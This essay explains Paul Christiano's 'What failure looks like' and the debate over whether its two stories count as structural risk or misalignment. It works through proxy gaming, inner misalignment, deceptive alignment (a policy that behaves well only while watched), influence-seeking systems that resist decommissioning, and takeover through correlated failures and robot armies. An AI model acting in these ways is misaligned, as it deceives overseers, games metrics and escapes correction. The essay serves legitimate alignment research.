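# "What failure looks like" (2019): why its two stories are classified as different kinds of AI risk

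## The two stories and the categories used to sort AI risks

*What failure looks like* is a short essay that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. It tells two stories of how people could lose control of their future to AI systems. In Part I, "You get what you measure", institutions rely more and more on AI systems that optimize measurable proxies for what people want, such as reported crime in place of actual crime, and society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In Part II, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and these eventually take control. Christiano calls the first ending "going out with a whimper" and the second "going out with a bang".

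Christiano thought AI failure would probably look more ordinary than the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. In both stories, AI progress is gradual enough that many organizations are using AI across the economy before anything goes badly wrong. If progress were much faster, he expected events to be closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI laboratory. He did not claim that any of these concerns were new, and he expected the two problems to interact.

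Writers who sort AI risks into kinds agree that Part II is misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their developers or operators did not intend. They classify Part I in different ways. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, include both parts among seven prominent AI takeover scenarios, in which AI systems with goals that people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, lists Part I among the risks that arise from the incentives of competent and well-meaning people. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by a team at DeepMind, separates the technical cause of a catastrophe from the path that leads to it. The two paths it describes are the interaction of many AI systems and a misaligned system that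 seeks power. Much of this disagreement depends on what the category names mean.

### Misuse, accident and structure

The structural category comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which appeared five weeks before Christiano's essay. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a self-guiding bomb. An accident occurs when an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

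Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer and offers earlier places to intervene. Their example is the role of railways in the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring about the war and widen it.

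Structural risk is harm that comes from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single system or user at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe in effect test for it by supposing that one agent in the story, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, had behaved differently. That change would considerably reduce the danger in a case of misuse or accident, but would leave it about the same in a structural case, because someone else in the same position would have done the same thing. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

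AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it helped states track each other's hidden missile submarines, a government with only defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Existing pressures can also shape AI, as they did before a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the pedestrian in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

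The Uber crash is an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts this, and recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than a fixed list of risks. However, it concludes that Part I is "in fact disjoint from misuse and accident risks", because in that story competitive pressure leads people to hand over control step by step without malice or incompetence.

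That conclusion depends on a shift in the meaning of "accident". The post begins with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, in which the defining feature of an accident is unintended behaviour by the AI system. When the post discusses Part I, the defining feature has become human incompetence. An AI system that deceives customers to raise a profit figure may well be doing something its owners never intended, however competent they are, and under the original definition that is still an accident.

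Others have found these terms ambiguous for similar reasons. In a comment on the January 2023 forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them. The word "structural", by contrast, suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post noted that lawyers make finer distinctions. Between intent and pure accident, they distinguish side effects that someone foresaw, risks that someone knowingly took, and risks that someone should have known about.

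### Alignment, outer and inner

Misalignment belongs to a different set of terms, which describe what an AI system is trying to do rather than who is to blame. Christiano presented his two stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he had defined intent alignment as an AI system trying to do what its operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want.

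Christiano's definition of alignment concerns motives, not competence. An assistant might buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. Christiano calls this assistant aligned because it is trying to please its employer. For the same reason, it will ask about the employer's tastes when asking seems worth the interruption. A better-informed assistant would be more useful but no more aligned. A machine built to maximize the number of apples in the house would also start by buying apples, but it would keep buying them after being told that the employer prefers oranges.

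Christiano conceded that the definition was very imprecise. Nobody knows quite how to apply words such as "intention" or "motive" to a trained system. He thought it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize theirs.

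*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) examined that gap three months after Christiano's essay. Three things ought to match: the goal developers have in mind, the objective they write down for the training process, and the objective, if any, that the trained system pursues. Outer misalignment is a gap between the developers' goal and the written objective, so a system that faithfully pursues the written objective still does something people do not want. Inner misalignment is a gap between the written objective and the one the system has acquired.

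Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and during training all the doors happen to be red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn identical rewards, so training cannot favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head competently for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues use the term only for trained systems that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some internal objective. Other writers apply it to any system that has acquired a goal other than its training objective.

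The classifications repeatedly use two related terms. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a student might copy a classmate's homework to get a good mark. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that behaved well in training pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, as the agent in the maze did.

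### Part I: you get what you measure

The story begins with the difference between tasks that give quick, clear results and tasks that don't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, or build a good model of his behaviour and search it for whatever would lead him to vote for her. Trial and error works here because each attempt soon produces a clear result. But no quick result shows whether an attempt has helped Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because that decision depends on the kind of society he hopes for and on what Alice would do to it over many years. Christiano argues that helping Bob well requires understanding the matter and knowing why a given step will turn out well.

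Many goals have a counterpart that is easier to measure or achieve. It is easier to measure whether a person feels less uncertain than whether they know more, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live a good life. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase wealth on paper than effective control over resources.

Machine learning widens the gap because it lets people use trial and error on an enormous scale, testing huge numbers of strategies and searching vast ranges of possible actions. This search needs a score to guide it, so machine learning strengthens institutions' existing tendency to pursue goals they can measure. Human deliberation about the future, which now has real influence over society's direction, does not improve at the same rate. In Christiano's story, optimization towards measurable goals eventually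 outweighs it.

"What failure looks like" predicts that people will try to harness this power by building proxies for what they care about, and it gives four examples of proxies that stop tracking what they stood for. Corporations will serve consumers as measured by profit, but eventually they will make that profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors will try to use their profits from these corporations to affect the world, but their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. Police forces will reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, but eventually they will do so by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators will pass laws optimized to look as though they address real problems, which is easiest once the public can no longer perceive the problems and hears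 a convincing account of where the world is heading.

In a hypothetical city, victims report all 1,000 crimes that occur each year. The city wants less crime, so it chooses the policing policy that leads to the fewest reports. Policy A prevents 200 crimes, leaving 800 crimes and 800 reports. Policy B prevents 50 crimes and deters 400 of the remaining 950 victims from reporting, leaving 950 crimes and 550 reports. The city therefore chooses B, although prevention accounts for only 50 of the 450 fewer reports. Nobody in city hall asked for intimidation, and an official who saw only the yearly total would conclude that B was more than twice as good as A.

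Maximizing a proxy does not always do damage. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works out when it does, starting from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In a simple example, two things matter, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and the true value of a state is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, and neither quantity can be below zero. The best possible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Happiness is easy to measure and beauty is not, so the optimizer counts only *x*. It shifts resources from beauty to happiness until *y* is 0 and *x* is about 4.25, which lowers the true value to about 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level.

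Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A society that began with 3 each of beauty and happiness, worth 6, is worse off. One that began with 2 of each, worth 4, is slightly better off, because its gain in happiness outweighs its loss of beauty. Neth uses this point to counter the stronger claim that optimizing a proxy must end in harm. The theorem describes the long-run outcome, and the size of the damage depends on how low the neglected features can fall. Christiano's story also allows for a gain, since people in it do get richer for a while. But his examples are harsher than the arithmetic in one respect, because happiness in Neth's example is valuable in itself, whereas a drop in reported crime benefits no one if it happens because victims are too frightened to file reports.

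People notice such failures, and at first they can repair them. The officials in the invented city might start telephoning residents to ask whether they have been victims of crime. If people answer frankly, the survey counts 800 victims under policy A and 950 under policy B, so A wins. But the officials keep searching for policies, now using the survey as the score. A policy that prevents 50 crimes and leaves 300 of the 950 victims too afraid to admit anything on the telephone scores 650 and again beats A. The officials can keep fixing the survey as long as they can work out what went wrong. In Christiano's account, the system eventually grows too complex for that. People then have to find repairs by trial and error, and judge those repairs, too, by something they can measure. Finally, the optimizers work against large attempts at reform, since a reform would lower the numbers they are there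 to raise.

The essay is brief about why nobody stops the process in time, and Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, set out to fill the gap. He lists five mechanisms that could lock the situation in:

- Competition punishes restraint. A police chief who gives up a cheap predictive system because of its side effects may see reported crime rise and lose the job.
- Those who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
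- It is unclear whether anything is wrong, because the available figures look good and the case against them rests on a vague sense of loss.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them.
- The systems resist correction, because switching them off or changing their objectives would lower their scores.

Even a narrow system could do the last of these to a small degree. Clarke imagines an automated police service that works only to minimize complaints before the end of the day. A long propaganda campaign would not help it do that, but the service could offer better protection to people who do not complain.

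Clarke looked for precedents and found the closest in the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes traded land for guns and metal tools, which each tribe needed because its neighbours were acquiring them, and trade at first left them better off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. When Māori interests later conflicted with their own, the colonists broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Clarke called this kind of reasoning far from decisive. Shah, reviewing the post, thought dependence and active resistance were the main reasons to expect lock-in and gave the other three less weight. This matters for classification because the first three mechanisms work entirely through people and institutions, while resistance requires AI systems that act against their operators.

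A commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that the process would get so far, because the story seems to depend on human reasoning staying about as strong as it is now, when people could use capable AI to improve it. People could do this if developers knew how to train AI for the purpose. But Christiano lists helping a person find out what is true among the goals that are hard to measure, and contrasts it with persuading them, which is easy to measure. An assistant trained on whether users *feel* enlightened would make things worse.

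There is no clear moment of failure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements press for reform without knowing what to reform. A state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people remain divided, because the forces taking control away from humans look for a time like corporate lobbying or ordinary agents serving themselves at their principals' expense. One can also argue in good faith that the AI systems' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the end, human values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one. The essay leaves open how bad this would be. Clarke's possibilities range from a slow extinction, like that of insect species today, to people living better than they do now while most of the future's resources go to other ends.

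### Part II: influence-seeking systems

Some patterns of behaviour tend to spread because they expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large system, it can come to dominate unless rivals or a deliberate effort restrain it. He used "influence" to mean control over people, resources and institutions, and confirmed in the comments that command of the military was a central case. Other authors call seeking this kind of influence "power-seeking".

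Machine learning could introduce such patterns because training is a search over policies, the rules by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. Training tries vast numbers of policies and refines those that perform well on the training objective, and developers deploy the best of them. If progress continues, some of these policies will include a detailed understanding of the world and will adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals. Suppose one of them seeks influence. Developers use high-scoring systems more widely and give them more responsibility, so a policy that understands this will score well in order to gain influence. Training then keeps it because it scores well, just as it keeps a policy that does what the developers wanted.

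Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while the intended goal is one narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are more common among capable policies. But training gradually changes successful policies, so it might settle on one that roughly does the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. This reassurance weakens as systems improve. If a system has that sophistication but still understands its intended goal imperfectly, a small increase in influence-seeking will raise its score as much as a small improvement in its understanding. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

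The invented city can also have a policy of this kind, policy C, which has the goal of keeping its position. It accurately models how the city chooses, so it behaves exactly like B while anyone is watching.

| Policy | Crimes committed | Reports | Conduct when nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | the same |
| B | 950 | 550 | the same |
| C | 950 | 550 | whatever keeps it in its position |

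Nobody can tell B from C by the score. C is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system has learned what the training objective is and satisfies it as a means to some other end. More data of the same sort would not help the city tell the two apart, because C produces whatever figures B would.

Looking for influence-seeking systems can make matters worse. If the city gives more responsibility to policies that seem harmless, then seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain responsibility. A weak test for harmlessness rewards whichever policy games it best. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system. These efforts work only while the people or machines behind them understand more than the influence-seekers do. When AI systems reason better than people, the immune system must itself be automated, and if it is built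 with machine learning, it could become influence-seeking too.

The argument does not depend on a particular training method. Engineers who repeatedly adjusted an automated company and kept whichever version performed best would be running the same kind of search. The influence-seeking reasoning could also be spread across an economy of interacting agents instead of residing in one computer. People might prevent influence-seeking from emerging by building systems from parts they understood. Once it had emerged, a complicated and decentralized world would only give it more opportunities.

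For a long time little of this is visible. Influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful and looking innocuous. They make money for themselves and their owners, or give policy advice sensible enough that officials keep consulting them. Occasionally one fails spectacularly. An automated corporation steals money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system, once its bad behaviour is detected, seizes resources and tries to prevent its own decommissioning. By then people broadly understand the danger, but they cannot say how large it is, and precautions are expensive. Dealing promptly with each small failure may also prevent the medium-sized one that would have persuaded everybody to act.

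Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. Until then, influence-seekers have reason to behave well because people can replace a system that misbehaves. Once society is that dependent, a system may gain more from holding power after a collapse than from following the rules before it. In the city example, policy B would keep suppressing reports even if nobody could switch it off, because its only goal is fewer reports, while policy C would have no further reason to suppress them.

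The breakdown probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. A few automated systems go wrong in response to the local shock and make it worse. This exposes other systems to conditions unlike any they were trained on, so they fail too, and frightened people make mistakes that add to the failures. At first this may look like any other breakdown of a complex system, but it differs because it leaves behind influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated for people to remove.

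Humans can also lose control without any visible catastrophe. As governments automate their bureaucracies, police forces and armies, leaders come to depend on complex automated systems for their authority. A military leader might then give an order and find that nothing happens, and any response would have to go through the same systems.

Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, objected to the sudden version in the comments. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another and guard against it. Every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but nobody expects this because they can't bind themselves to a joint plan. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer route to influence than continued cooperation, for instance if the systems predicted that people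 would otherwise unite to take their influence back. He added that correlated defections have happened without much coordination, as when many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period. Ngo allowed that coordination would be fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries and difficult among systems as powerful as companies. He mostly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way, so his objection applies more to the sudden catastrophe than to the loss of control.

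Readers disagreed even about what to call Part II. Ben Pace, who summarized the essay and its discussion, labeled the two stories "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action". He wrote that the systems in Part II take clear adversarial action, whereas those in Part I are "just trying to do their jobs very well". One reader objected that "enemy" suggests hostile people or hateful machines, when Christiano's worry was that developers would train such systems by accident. Pace replied that accident and adversarial action were much the same thing here. Neither doubted that the systems had goals nobody had meant to give them.

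A note on Pace's summary is headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, though his contrast can make them sound like simple tools. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* likewise begins both stories with the same agentic systems, which in the whimper story are trained on proxies such as "maximise positive feedback from your operator". A capable system of this sort may also fight to keep its position. Christiano wrote that there is no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy, and the law-enforcement system that resists decommissioning could be an example of either. It might be a policy like B, which resists because the number of reports would go up if it were switched off, or equally a policy like C, which defends its position for its own sake.

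## What Christiano claimed about each story

Christiano wrote both stories to describe what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, so by his definition Part I involves misaligned AI, just as Part II does.

The two stories also take place in the same world. In *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking systems emerge in an economy where proxies are already failing. Once those systems are firmly established, the world of Part I can quickly become a much worse one in which people lose control completely. The two kinds of failure are not clearly separated, so an early breakdown might belong to either story.

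This left open how bad Part I could get without Part II. Christiano said more about that in replies to readers than in the essay. The most useful exchanges were with Wei Dai and the researcher Carl Shulman in 2019, and with Richard Ngo in 2021.

### Scenarios outside intent alignment

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Dai wrote that AI could go wrong in so many separate ways that even one broad story might not cover most of the probability. He offered five scenarios that the essay left out or underemphasized. Christiano agreed that two of them would make his stories worse and set the other three aside.

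| Dai's scenario | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| AI-powered propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane | a different problem |
| Groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AIs, which do too little to correct their owners' philosophical mistakes, and build utopias that are terrible or waste better possibilities | a different problem |
| AI-managed companies merge until one AI runs a country's whole economy, gains a decisive advantage and turns on humanity | a factor that adds to the risk |
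| AIs fix their values early, to make merging easier or to guard against manipulation, and preserve a bad version of human values | a different problem |
| Plenty of computing hardware is already waiting when the last piece of general AI falls into place, and the stereotyped sudden takeover happens after all | a factor that adds to the risk |

Christiano wanted to describe failure under something close to business as usual. Readers who doubt that AI progress will be sudden, or that a war will break out, can then ask whether any risk remains without either. He described the three scenarios he set aside as "not related to intent alignment per se", although AI systems that try to do what people want might help deal with them.

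Dai thought this was the opposite of the natural answer. Companies run by AI would merge because AIs lack humans' coordination costs, and that seemed to him a separate problem from intent alignment. But mass propaganda looked to him like an extreme case of Part I, in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure.

Christiano's definition of intent alignment partly explains his answers. A merged AI economy that was trying to do what people wanted would not turn on them, so that disaster requires misaligned AI as well as a merger. Propaganda does not require misaligned AI, because a political campaign might tell an AI system to change voters' minds by any means available, and a system that obeys is aligned with the campaign, whatever it does to the voters. But if a voter asks her own AI adviser to help her choose, and it steers her towards whichever answer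 she will rate most highly, the adviser is misaligned, and she may end up just as badly misled.

Some of Christiano's examples are ambiguous in the same way. The advisers in Part I who deceive investors are plainly failing the people they work for, but an AI system that raises profits by manipulating customers might be failing the shareholders or doing what they asked for.

Dai then asked what follows from putting a risk in one category rather than another, and whether anyone should act differently as a result. Christiano did not answer in that thread. His earlier reply implies part of an answer, because a complete technical solution to intent alignment would still leave the three problems he had set aside. Dai also explained that he had misread "failure" as any failure to prevent AI risk, partly because a formatting bug on another site that displays LessWrong posts had led him to miss the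 sentence about intent alignment. He still worried that readers would remember one vivid story and come to think of it as the main or only danger.

Another reader, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make these problems worse. He said that human organizations already pursue goals that are easy to measure, and already contain people who seek influence, whom others can usually keep in check to some degree. He thought the preference for measurable goals was a limitation of current machine learning, and that an AI with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too.

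Christiano agreed that AI need not always be best at easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which largely meant trying many things and repeating what works, or predicting what will work and doing that. He added that getting past this limitation would, in a sense, require "solving alignment". This is the most direct reason he gave for treating Part I as an alignment problem. If developers can train AI systems to raise reported life satisfaction but cannot train them to help people live good lives, they have not worked out how to make AI try to do what they want. This would be true even if no system were hostile or deceptive.

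### Whether the stories end in an armed takeover

Shulman objected that Christiano's phrasing of the ending "systematically misleads readers" into believing that no robot armies seize control of the world. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by the time of these failures, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would command force that people could not overcome even if they united.

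As evidence, Shulman quoted Dylan Matthews's article about the essay on the news site Vox. Matthews wrote that the first scenario envisioned human irrelevance, not exactly human extinction. He described the world after Part II as still containing machines that are very good at persuading people. He had taken "influence" to mean social influence, the kind a company founder needs over investors or a campaigner needs over members of Congress. Shulman said this missed the point that systems trying to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed unless people weed them out.

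Christiano agreed that the article had misread Part II, and thought his choice of word had probably caused the misreading. He still preferred "influence" to "power", because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is. He also corrected a passage in which Matthews described the danger as AI systems becoming worse at their intended tasks. Christiano instead worried that influence-seeking systems would eventually come into conflict with people while being much more capable than them. He considered the article's account of Part I more accurate.

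Christiano and Shulman still differed over how much to say about armies. Christiano expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. He thought dwelling on armies might make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only delay failure. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion whatever the route, and that saying so helps readers understand how the story ends. Christiano conceded that he had communicated the end state badly and that "lots of obvious destruction", his phrase for the result of Part II, was an understatement. Ngo became less confident in the scenario when he later reread the essay. He could not tell whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure to make a collapse permanent, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop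 people from dealing with them one at a time.

Christiano accepted that robot armies matter a good deal in Part II, but he did not expect them to be a problem at first in Part I, where people have failed only at choosing the right objectives. He expected that people could build systems that actually avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to take actions that should lead to videos human reviewers would rate as acceptable. Anyone can see whether robots are killing people. But the videos would still look fine when society had gone badly off course, because noticing that anything was wrong would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow.

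Christiano thought that much AI safety discussion had this backwards. People asked how to give an AI an objective that would stop it from killing everyone, found answers that seemed to work, and became optimistic about methods he considered totally inadequate. He thought the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone was inner misalignment, which he also called by an older name, "optimization daemons", meaning optimizers that arise unintentionally inside a trained system.

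Another commenter, John Maxwell, brought up an AI system trained on a boat-racing game with a badly chosen reward, which collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He argued that if wanting power-ups led a system to seek influence, the boat should have finished the race to win its supervisors' trust. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system because the training process selects for it, not about systems that seek influence because it helps with a goal someone has specified. At this stage, therefore, he traced Part I to objectives that people had chosen badly and Part II to goals that emerged in training without anyone choosing them.

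Shulman doubted that a badly chosen objective would stay so harmless, and he quoted an earlier essay by Christiano on how an AI system would behave if its developers made no special effort to align it. The essay described a system whose real aim is to make its sensors show good things happening, which is often much easier to achieve by controlling what reaches the sensors than by improving the world. The system might work with an outside attacker who secretly corrupts a camera, or copy itself to another server and arrange the corruption from there. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no company would build such a system, or only meant that the hacked cameras would come before the armies.

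Christiano replied that the earlier essay described a problem that he thought people would probably solve. His median expectation was that intent alignment would go well enough to avoid catastrophe. Where it did not, he expected people typically to solve enough of the problem to prevent the most overt failures, such as compromised sensors and killings, at least for a long time relative to the pace of events. Most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints. A weaker AI could notice these, and training could then penalize the behaviour. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late. People only needed access to some AI that behaved well and could help defend them, so not every company had to build safe systems.

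Christiano suspected that he and Shulman had different overall expectations. The better someone expects things to go, the more realistic they will find near misses compared with total failures. Part I looks mild partly because he was describing how a fairly successful effort might still fall short.

Christiano admitted that Part I was also misleading about what happens next. He agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps in "O(year)", meaning on the order of a year. He expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosive technological growth, so the stage that Part I describes could look brief to an outside observer. For example, if someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) by 2050, people may not care much about what happened in 2048 and 2049. He considered the last sentence of Part I the most misleading,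 because it jumps ahead to people spreading through the stars with their values as one force among many.

Christiano focused on the earlier stage because he believed people could still change the outcome then. He thought it would be far too late once robot armies were killing everyone, and that it would be common sense to blame the earlier moment when events got out of control. He also thought that picturing killer robots leads people to underestimate how hard alignment is, and he wanted a description that would hold up even if his views about the singularity were wrong.

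Shulman accepted the clarification but thought such a middle stage would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation caused by maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they could no longer reverse those harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. The only lasting compromise he could imagine was a patchwork of states in which, for example, AI systems and their robot armies had taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI systems and robot armies remained under human control.

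The commenter SoerenMind objected to the hopeful half of this argument, saying that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so people could rely only on solutions they could check. This is the same problem as in Part I, because it is easier to measure whether an alignment method looks convincing than whether it works.

### Ngo's reading of Part I as a story about narrow AI

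In 2021 Ngo examined risks that do not depend on AI systems being autonomous agents with general abilities, and he included Part I among them. He understood Christiano to argue that competition would push institutions to use narrow AI tools trained on simple metrics, and that the combined effect would be a slow catastrophe. He found this very hard to believe because new technologies usually do more good than harm, and because people usually try to stop the uses that harm them and should try harder as the harm grows. He thought Christiano's argument needed four premises to overcome both expectations, and he challenged each of them.

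The first claim was that the essay's examples are plausible. Ngo accepted that AI could be used to manipulate people, but argued that several of the examples require far more. A system that practises extortion has to avoid an arrest that might come months later, and it is unclear how anyone would train a narrow tool on such a delayed result. A police system that hides its failures has to stop independent surveys from revealing them. If it does so through a deliberate plan that overcomes human objections, it is a misaligned general agent rather than a narrow tool. General systems should also be easier to train on vague goals, as people are. Christiano therefore had to explain why an AI flexible enough to be dangerous would not also be flexible enough to learn what people meant.

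The second premise was that AI would strengthen existing pressures to pursue measurable goals. Ngo thought those pressures were weak. In his view, voters rarely look closely at legislation, and public opinion has little power to change the police or government bureaucracies. The biggest technology companies had huge cash reserves, so they didn't have to cut every corner, and governments could punish them if they caused serious harm. He thought the main driver of the economy was innovation, which is hard to measure.

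The third premise is that states will fall behind if they slow down. Ngo was unsure how strong this incentive was, and did not think the United States seemed very worried about China. Even in a new cold war, military advantage would probably depend on a few pivotal technologies, which countries could develop without remaking all of society. A race for economic growth would give governments more reason to supervise markets closely.

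The last premise was that the whole system would become too complex for people to correct. Ngo answered that an automated economy would be in many respects easier to understand than today's, because planners could track far more of it. He also saw no reason why millions of systems with different simple goals would all push society in one direction, since their efforts might mostly cancel out.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw the distinction of narrowness or agency that these objections assumed, and that he did not think the essay mentioned either. When Ngo asked whether the systems in Part I also have a detailed understanding of the world and adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals, he said yes. The phrase "trial and error" had caused some of the confusion. In Part I it describes how people choose among systems by looking at results, and the systems they choose may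 understand very well what they are doing.

Ngo asked why the first story was called "You get what you measure" if Christiano was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measured objective. Christiano confirmed that Part I is the case where people can get what they measure and Part II is the case where they cannot. He expected reality to be a "complicated mish-mash" of the two. A system's motives might come partly from its training objective and partly from chance or the network's design, much as human motives seem to come only partly from reproductive fitness.

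Christiano also described how the first story turns into the second. Suppose training produces a system that aims for a good evaluation. Its target could be the figures that reach its training process, the dataset that holds them, or the sensors that produce them. Training does not determine which, but a system that pursues any of these targets far enough will seek control over whatever might interfere with it. In the limit, this amounts to maximizing influence, so the first story "continuously fades into scenario 2".

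He also responded to some of the individual premises. He argued that firms and people whose goals are easy to measure do better on average, so they come to control a growing share of resources even if competition is no fiercer than before. He thought falling behind China ranked quite high among American policymakers' concerns. He considered the benefits Ngo expected from AI compatible with the story, because Part I is about relative influence. Until now, only people have steered the future. Even if AI makes human reasoning much more effective, automated reasoning can improve faster and take over a larger share of the steering.

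Ngo offered Facebook's news feed as something that steers the future without being an agent, since it pushes society towards political polarization. Christiano said the feed steers the future only in the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. If the feed chose its actions *because* of their long-term effect on polarization, he would say it was steering, and he assumed Ngo would then call it an agent.

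Ngo added a note to his essay saying that his interpretation of Part I did not seem to be the intended one, and that he no longer fully endorsed that section but was keeping it for reference. The note headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* refers readers to this exchange. A classification that treats Part I as about simple tools and Part II as about agents therefore rests on a reading that Christiano rejected and that Ngo, its best-known defender, stopped fully endorsing.

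### What Ngo and Christiano continued to dispute

After they cleared up the question of agency, they still disagreed about training. Developers can easily reward a system for results that arrive within minutes or days. But Part I requires systems that pursue measurable goals over years, so something learned on short tasks has to carry over to long ones.

Christiano thought a system trained on short-term goals could come to pursue long-term ones in many ways. A system that has learned to predict the near future might apply the same method step by step to reach further ahead. One that has learned to group hours into days and days into weeks might go on to plan in months and years. A third might gather money and other flexible resources now to be well placed later. In several of these cases, the system's long-term aim would extend what its developers had rewarded in the short term, so if they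 had rewarded a proxy, the system would keep pursuing it.

Ngo did not think the proxy would carry over so neatly, because reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. He expected developers to train systems on a wide range of instructions, and the systems to learn a general tendency to follow them, with no special bias towards measurable goals. Christiano replied that the same training would also fit a system that does whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly, and that such a system would score better where people can be fooled. Ngo answered that for most of its training a system would not be good at fooling people and might not even have a concept of reward, so it would more naturally come to care about human intentions. He described his intuitions on this as very fuzzy.

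The other dispute was about checks after deployment. Ngo distinguished between feedback that is quick and easy enough to gather for use in training and evidence that takes more time and effort to gather but tells people whether a deployed system is doing its job. Thousands of researchers across whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had never trained on those studies would have had little opportunity to learn how to deceive the researchers. Selection for systems that happened to fool them would also be weak, because each round would take years.

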